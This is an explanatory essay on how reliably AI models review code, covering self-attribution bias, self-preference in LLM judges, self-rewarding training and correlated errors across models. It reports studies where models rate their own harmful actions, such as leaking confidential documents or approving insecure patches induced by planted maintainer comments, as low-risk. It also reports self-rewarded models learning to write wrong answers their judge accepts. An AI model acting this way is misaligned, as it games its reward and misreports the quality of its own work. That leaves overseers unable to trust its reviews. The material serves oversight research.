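- *Justified preference*: its function is better. A fair judge would agree, so there is nothing to correct.
- *Self-preference*: the judge favours its own output by more than the quality warrants. This can happen in a fresh context with no author's name attached, for example because the judge likes its own style.
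- *Self-attribution bias*: the judge is more lenient because the conversation presents the function as its own. The same function would get a lower rating elsewhere.

Reviewing code in a fresh context addresses self-attribution bias but not self-preference, because the model is still evaluating a function it wrote. Using a different model as the evaluator addresses self-preference, because that model did not write the function.

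The two biases also need different tests. A researcher can detect self-attribution bias by keeping the artefact fixed and changing only where it appears. Self-preference is harder to measure because it involves comparing work by different authors, which usually differs in quality.

### The same action in different positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran the simpler test on 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated code changes and actions on a computer, such as responding to a phishing email, in the same turn, in a later turn, or in a fresh context. The action was identical each time, so its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

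In one task, the models wrote patches for bugs from SWE-bench and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers summarised the ratings with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

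| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The decline came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches, while ratings for correct ones rose less. This is the worse kind of leniency for a gate, because a project that merges every patch rated above 7, for example, will merge more incorrect ones.

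Another task tested security. The researchers inserted comments into the source files as fake maintainers' notes that called for unsafe practices, such as database queries open to manipulation. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

In a simulation where an agent could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an actual disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large drops like this were five to ten times as common as large increases. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but not every model showed it in every setting.

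#### What did not cause or cure the bias

Telling a judge in a fresh context that it had written an insecure patch, or that another model had, typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Removing the author's name from a review prompt is therefore probably less useful than moving the code to a new conversation.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

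The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had actually generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A test of a self-reviewing agent therefore has to use the agent's own output. A developer who tests on a stored collection of other authors' code may find no problem, then deploy an agent that is lenient towards its own code.

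#### A fresh context as the cheap option

In practice, this means moving the artefact into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This requires no second supplier or retraining. It costs somewhat more than a follow-up question, because the provider can reuse stored computation in an existing conversation but has to process the code again in a new one. The extra cost seems easy to justify when the verdict decides whether code gets merged.

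These experiments used short, simple tasks. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix and did not study long sessions in which an agent makes many changes. The AUROC of 0.99 therefore isn't an estimate of how well a fresh reviewer would do on ordinary pull requests. The evidence supports the comparison between positions much better than it supports any individual figure.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

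Most research on self-preference concerns text, and much of it responds to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper examines whether models prefer their own writing *because* they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and picked the better one. Separately, it picked the one it had written.

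GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. Khullar and colleagues later found that labels hardly mattered, but their judges rated one patch at a time, and a label may matter more in a close choice between two similar texts.

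Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Their judges were also unreliable, since reversing the order of the two summaries changed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. The researchers averaged over both orders, which prevents a fixed preference for one position from being mistaken for self-preference. But a judge this unreliable will still often choose its own summary by chance when the other is better, and later researchers found that such choices had inflated many measurements of self-preference.

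### How much self-preference survives a control for quality

A model that writes better answers should prefer them more often, so its raw preference for its own answers is weak evidence of bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons, while the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it preferred them more often than Llama did.

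Chen and colleagues therefore measure bias as the difference between the judge's preference for its own answers and the panel's preference for those same answers. Larger models were less biased. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, and one with 14 billion had a bias of 2.1. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

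A small difference from the panel can also hide large errors. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *u* the share of its worse answers that it wrongly votes for, and *m* the share of its better answers that it wrongly votes against. The measured bias is then

(1 − *a*)*u* − *am*

If *a* is one half and both error rates are 30%, the bias is zero even though the judge is wrong in 30% of comparisons. For a gate, *u* matters most because it describes credit for inferior work.

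#### Guessing that looks like narcissism

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined those undeserved votes more closely in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also not be able to tell a good solution from a bad one. If it guesses, it votes for its own wrong answer about half the time, and earlier studies would have counted all of those votes as self-preference.

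As a control, the researchers took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from a third model. The judge now had no answer of its own to favour, but the question was just as hard. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own worse answer compared with the third model's.

On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, leaving 10.4%. In all, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one, and about half no longer had a statistically significant result. The remainder varied widely.

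| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The GPT-4 result comes from a reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries about 47% of the time, but other models' worse summaries about 70%. In that sample of 104 articles, its apparent self-preference was a general difficulty in recognising the better summary. GPT-5 decided which summary was better, so the result depends on its judgments.

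The 10.4% figure is based on an average of relative reductions, so it doesn't show how much bias a typical judge has left. A judge that ends up disfavouring itself counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which partly cancels out the judges that still favour themselves. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its original score.

Roytburg and colleagues also found that larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A large model may make few mistakes overall and still favour itself in the cases where its answer is worse.

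#### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for answer quality by comparing only answers that two other models had scored almost equally. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

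Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards itself, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the designated answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with 42.2% for the designated answer. A team that replaces self-review with a separate judge to avoid leniency might therefore sometimes make the review more lenient.

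A score near zero doesn't guarantee a good judge. Llama 3.2 3B was almost perfectly neutral, but only because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders. Yang and colleagues therefore also check whether a judge can recognise a large difference in quality before calling it objective.

A related method keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give it. This controls for answer quality, so a model does not appear biased merely for ranking its own good answers highly. It can still appear biased if the other judges all penalize its style.

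#### Attempts to correct the judge

Asking a judge model to be fair is not enough to remove self-preference. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a prompt warning Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference corrected none of its wrong votes for its own summaries. Editing the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of them, but the edits that achieved this also changed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary.

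Other changes have helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and suggests style accounts for part of the preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

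These results are less direct evidence about code review than Khullar and colleagues' experiment, because most of them concern a choice between two answers, whereas an AI reviewer usually sees one pull request and decides whether it is good enough. It would be sensible to start with a fresh context, then measure how often the particular reviewer passes bad code from its own model. If it accepts bad patches from its own model more often than equally bad patches from others, a different model is worth the extra trouble.

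### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *self-rewarding training*, a model generates answers, judges them, and learns from its own judgments. This requires no human labels or reference answers, which are expensive to produce and don't exist for many tasks. Checking an answer is also sometimes easier than finding one, so a model might judge answers better than it generates them and improve by learning from those judgments. As the model gets better at the task, it may also become a better judge.

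In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answers questions about a generator's solution, and favourable answers increase the generator's reward. When a model served as its own evaluator, its reasoning accuracy improved strongly at first. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that the evaluator approved.

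Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts stabilised training and prevented the collapse. This is encouraging because developers can often label that share of tasks. Stopping training before accuracy fell also avoided the damage, but this requires a separate set of correct answers to determine when to stop, and it doesn't fix the evaluator's weakness.

#### When errors become more convincing

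*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a case with almost no initial gain. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The same model judged each answer without a reference solution, and training made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou measured the result against the true answers, which were not used in training.

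| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 716 | 938 |
| Correct | 209 | 202 |

At least 736 of the 938 accepted answers were therefore wrong. The wrong answers had become more plausible during training, so a more lenient judge cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the new wrong answers, and it accepted 89% of them, up from 65% of the old ones. The new wrong answers also misled judges from other developers.

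To confirm the cause, Zhou ran the same training with a reward for correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. With this reward, the judge's overestimate of accuracy stayed almost unchanged, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

The size of the possible overestimate depends on how often the model is wrong. If its accuracy is *a*, the judge accepts a share *F* of wrong answers and rejects a share *M* of correct ones, the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

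(1 − *a*)*F* − *aM*

A judge can overestimate a model's accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. At 20% accuracy, the overestimate can be as large as 80 percentage points. When the models could reason before answering and were right 76% to 88% of the time, it was only 9 to 13 points. Self-rewarding is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model can't yet do, which are also the tasks where a developer most wants it to improve.

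#### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. In the first procedure, the proposed answer apparently influenced a calculation that was meant to be independent.

The second procedure works because the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. A wrong answer therefore passes only if the judge has independently made the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge answers wrongly, which was about 7% of the time here. When Zhou used such a judge to supply the training reward, the judge's false-pass rate stayed at zero.

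The procedure requires a judge that can solve the task and answers that a program can compare. It is harder to apply to a whole code change, since two correct interpreters can have very different code. But a reviewer could work out what `"abcdef"[::2]` and a few other expressions should return before reading the submission, then run them. The experiments covered fairly small models, so it is unclear how severe the problem would be in a leading developer's training run.

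### Separate generator and evaluator agents

Developers also separate the two roles within a single working session, where the evaluator's findings guide revisions instead of training. Anthropic built such a system for long programming tasks, taking inspiration from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, the system has three agents:

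1. A planner turns a short request into a detailed specification.
2. A generator builds the features in stages.
3. An evaluator operates the running application through an automated browser and reports problems against set criteria.

The generator then revises its work, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic separated the roles because agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, most noticeably in visual design, where no test can show whether a page looks good. Anthropic also had to tune the evaluator to be sceptical and write criteria that let it grade matters of taste.

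The evaluator's access to the running application may be as important as its separate role. If a button does nothing, the evaluator can find out by pressing it instead of relying on the generator's account or on how plausible the code looks. A judge that only reads code is in a weaker position, like the judge in Zhou's experiment that only read answers.

Anthropic compared the system with a single agent. According to Reliable Data Engineering's *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (2026), the single agent cost $9 and delivered broken software, while the three-agent system cost $200 and turned a one-sentence request into a working program for making retro games. This shows that the whole system can produce a much better result, but not how much the evaluator contributed, because the system also had a planner and cost about 22 times as much. A single agent with $200 to spend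 might have found some of its own mistakes.

GitHub's Rubber Duck, a reviewer built into the command-line version of Copilot, goes further by using a model from a different developer than the one whose work it reviews. It first offered a GPT model to review work by Claude, and in May GitHub added a Claude model to review work by GPT (GitHub, 2026). Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* gives the reasoning: models from different families have different training biases, so one may notice errors that another consistently misses.

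GitHub reports that adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. For example, if Sonnet alone solved 50 of 100 tasks and Opus solved 60, Sonnet with Rubber Duck would solve between 57 and 58. Because the baseline is Sonnet working alone, the figure combines the benefit of having any second review with the benefit of using another developer's model for it. A test that used a second Sonnet in a fresh context as the reviewer would separate the two.

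Rubber Duck's reviews are also advisory. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent passes its plan, code or tests to the reviewer and considers the criticism before continuing. The main agent therefore influences what the reviewer sees and decides what to do about its findings. This is reasonable for improving a draft, but if the review decides whether a change is merged, the project would have to start the review itself, give the reviewer the complete change, and make the result binding on the agent that wrote it.

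## How independent a second model is

GitHub pairs Claude with a GPT reviewer on the theory that models from different families make different mistakes. A second model is *isolated* from the first if the first can't alter its verdict, and *independent* if a failure by one makes a failure by the other no more or less likely. Isolation doesn't guarantee independence, because a fully isolated reviewer can still make all the same mistakes as the model it checks.

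Suppose an agent writes the ABS slicing code so that a negative step causes an error, when the slice should run backwards. A copy of the same model then reviews the code on another machine, in a fresh context, with instructions from the default branch and without the agent's explanations. The agent cannot influence this review, but the reviewer makes the same mistake about negative steps, so it accepts the error message as correct and approves the code. A model from another developer might avoid this mistake but still approve the code because of a persuasive comment in it.

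### What correlation costs

Suppose a gate blocks a change if either of two checks flags it, so a fault gets through only if both miss it. Let *p* be the share of faults the first check misses and *q* the share the second misses. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that gets through is *pq*.

If they aren't, the result also depends on the correlation *r* between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Here the covariance is the share of faults that both checks miss, minus *pq*, and the standard deviations are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranging gives the share of faults that both miss:

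*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Two checks that each miss 10% of faults together miss 1% if their misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.5, they together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second check still catches 90% of all faults, but only 45% of those the first one missed.

Correlation does more damage when the checks are good:

| Each check misses | Both miss if *r* = 0 | Both miss if *r* = 0.5 | Increase |
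|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | About 50 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.05% | About 500 times |

Two checks can be correlated without any contact between them, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose two in every eleven faults are hard, and each check independently misses a random 55% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 5.5%, as they would if *r* were 0.5.

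### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version and uses the majority's output. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

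In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a trusted reference program.

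The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students had apparently misunderstood the same parts of geometry and numerical analysis. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

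Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at extremely high levels of reliability. The last row of the table above suggests why. If two independent checks each miss one fault in a thousand, a tester would need about a million known faults to see both miss the same one.

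#### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. In a run of one million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, a different diagnosis from the one Knight and Leveson reached with the same document.

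Extra versions still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. So a second or third version may be worth having even when failures are far from independent, especially when an agent can write one with little effort.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared how varying the model, programming language and prompt affects whether programs fail independently. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Programs from different models failed on the same tests less often than programs from one model, but still far more often than chance would explain. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which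 is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so a team probably gains little independence by rewording the request to the same model.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Judging a program is a different task from writing one, but both require working out the right answer. The largest studies of shared mistakes use multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a question wrongly.

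| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The last column is calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting. This is rarely true of exam questions, so some of the excess comes from the questions. The differences between pairs are more informative. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and, where known, shared architecture.

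Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes any two good models look alike. The measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose, although the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

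So stronger models did agree more in their errors, at least among models available by early 2025. Neither study shows whether this has continued, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a benchmark, shows that shared errors remain common. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. If the errors had been independent, a vote of 15 fairly accurate models would have been nearly perfect.

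Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. We can't put these values into the formula for two checks, because they describe the size and direction of forecasting errors, not whether a reviewer misses a fault. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

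### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that compares an answer with its own will accept any mistake it shares. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to judge the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

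Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. This is an observed association, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability. It still suggests that ruling out self-review isn't enough to get a neutral judge.

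Two models can also resemble each other because one learned from the other. *Preference Leakage* (2025) covers cases where one model writes training data for a second, the *student*, and a judge related to the first model then grades the student. The judge may be the same model as the data generator, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The paper reports that judges favoured their related students on several benchmarks, and describes this bias as harder to detect than previously known biases of LLM judges.

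This complicates the advice to choose a reviewer from another company. The company that made the ABS agent may have trained it on text from the model that now reviews its code. An ABS maintainer has no practical way to find out, because developers seldom fully disclose their training data. The term "family" has no fixed meaning either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), for instance, puts a base model and its further-trained version in separate families because they behave so differently. It's safer to measure whether two models miss the same faults than to infer it from their names.

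### A strong reviewer or a different one

A team may have to choose between a strong reviewer related to the author and a weaker one from another developer. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of faults. The strong reviewer also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the existing check, so 5.5% of faults get past both. The weaker reviewer misses 30%, but if its misses were independent of the existing check's, only 3% of faults would get past both, making it the better choice. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.18, however, the weaker reviewer becomes the worse choice. That is a low threshold, given how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

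*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to return a final program.

| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
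|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 96 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 98 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude was the stronger author here and also the better reviewer of both sets of drafts. Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts, whereas GPT-5.5 should have repaired more if a different perspective mattered most. Ten drafts are too few to rule out some benefit from a different perspective. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 working drafts, many more than Claude did, but this was possible only because reviewers could change the code. A reviewer that could only approve or reject might have rejected some of those 13 drafts, which would waste time but let no fault through.

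Reviews that combine models look more promising. In an experiment in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model, reviewing in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. Two independent reviews with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. By the formula, the correlation between the two reviews' misses is about 0.31.

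GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude's review had missed, while a second Claude review added only 8. That looks like a strong argument for using another developer's model, but two details weaken it:

- Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second review in the comparison was simply a poor one.
- Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair (76 and 82 of 145 errors), a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was good at the task, not because it was different.

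The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude in a fresh session. Claude did best on code, and the outside models did best on tutorials. The study is also limited because a program matched the findings to the planted errors without a manual check, and the same-model records lack the original outputs. Errors that Claude planted deliberately also differ from those it would make unknowingly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the blind spots that a generator and its reviewer share.

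Smaller studies leave the question open. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a verifier checked an agent's tool use before execution. GPT-4.1 succeeded 86.1% of the time with a Claude verifier and 85.2% with itself, which is no real difference. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), models from two families reviewed the same code change, and each found problems the other had missed. The paper warns against attributing this to the difference in family, because two runs of one model also produce different findings and nobody had measured how different. A team that tries a second model should therefore run the first model twice as a baseline.

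On this evidence, it makes sense for ABS to choose a strong reviewer first and to prefer another developer's model only among reviewers of similar strength. It should still run the review in a fresh context, because Khullar and colleagues found that reviewers were lenient without one. It also shouldn't assume that a strong model judges its own work fairly, because Yang and colleagues found that more capable judges were often no less biased towards their own answers. The maintainers could settle the choice by running the candidates on old pull requests with known faults, then comparing how many of the faults that escaped the existing checks each one catches and how many good changes it wrongly rejects.

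### When tests or a person add more

A second model reads the same code as the first and may find the same errors plausible. A test runs the code, so it can fail a program that looks right to every model. ABS copies Python's slice notation, so a maintainer can use Python as a source of expected results, evaluating a few thousand random slices in both languages and investigating every difference. This would reveal a mishandled negative step even if every available model misunderstood it in the same way.

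Formal checks, which prove properties of a program mathematically, can add the same kind of evidence. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19. This doesn't measure their precision, since a reviewer that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. But the prover had identified the 19 they missed without relying on their judgement.

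Tests lose this advantage if their expected results come from the same misunderstanding as the code. An agent that believes a negative step should fail will write a test that expects an error, and its code will pass. Asking a second model to write the tests helps only if that model reads the specification differently. ABS would do better to take expected results from the maintainers, Python, or users' examples.

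A person adds most when the specification is unclear, as it was for many of the shared failures that Ron and colleagues traced. If the request for slices doesn't mention negative steps, a second model has to guess what the maintainers want, and may well guess the same as the first. The maintainer who asked for the feature knows what it should do, or can decide. But people can also make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and a person who approves requests all day may catch very little, as happened with Anthropic's paid testers.

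A project can save that person's attention for the cases where two checks disagree. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap control system used two separately written programs. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew had to land with backup procedures. ABS could merge routine changes when the tests and the reviewer both pass them, and ask a maintainer when the two disagree. Faults that both checks miss would still get through. To estimate how often that happens, a maintainer should also read a random sample of the changes that passed both.
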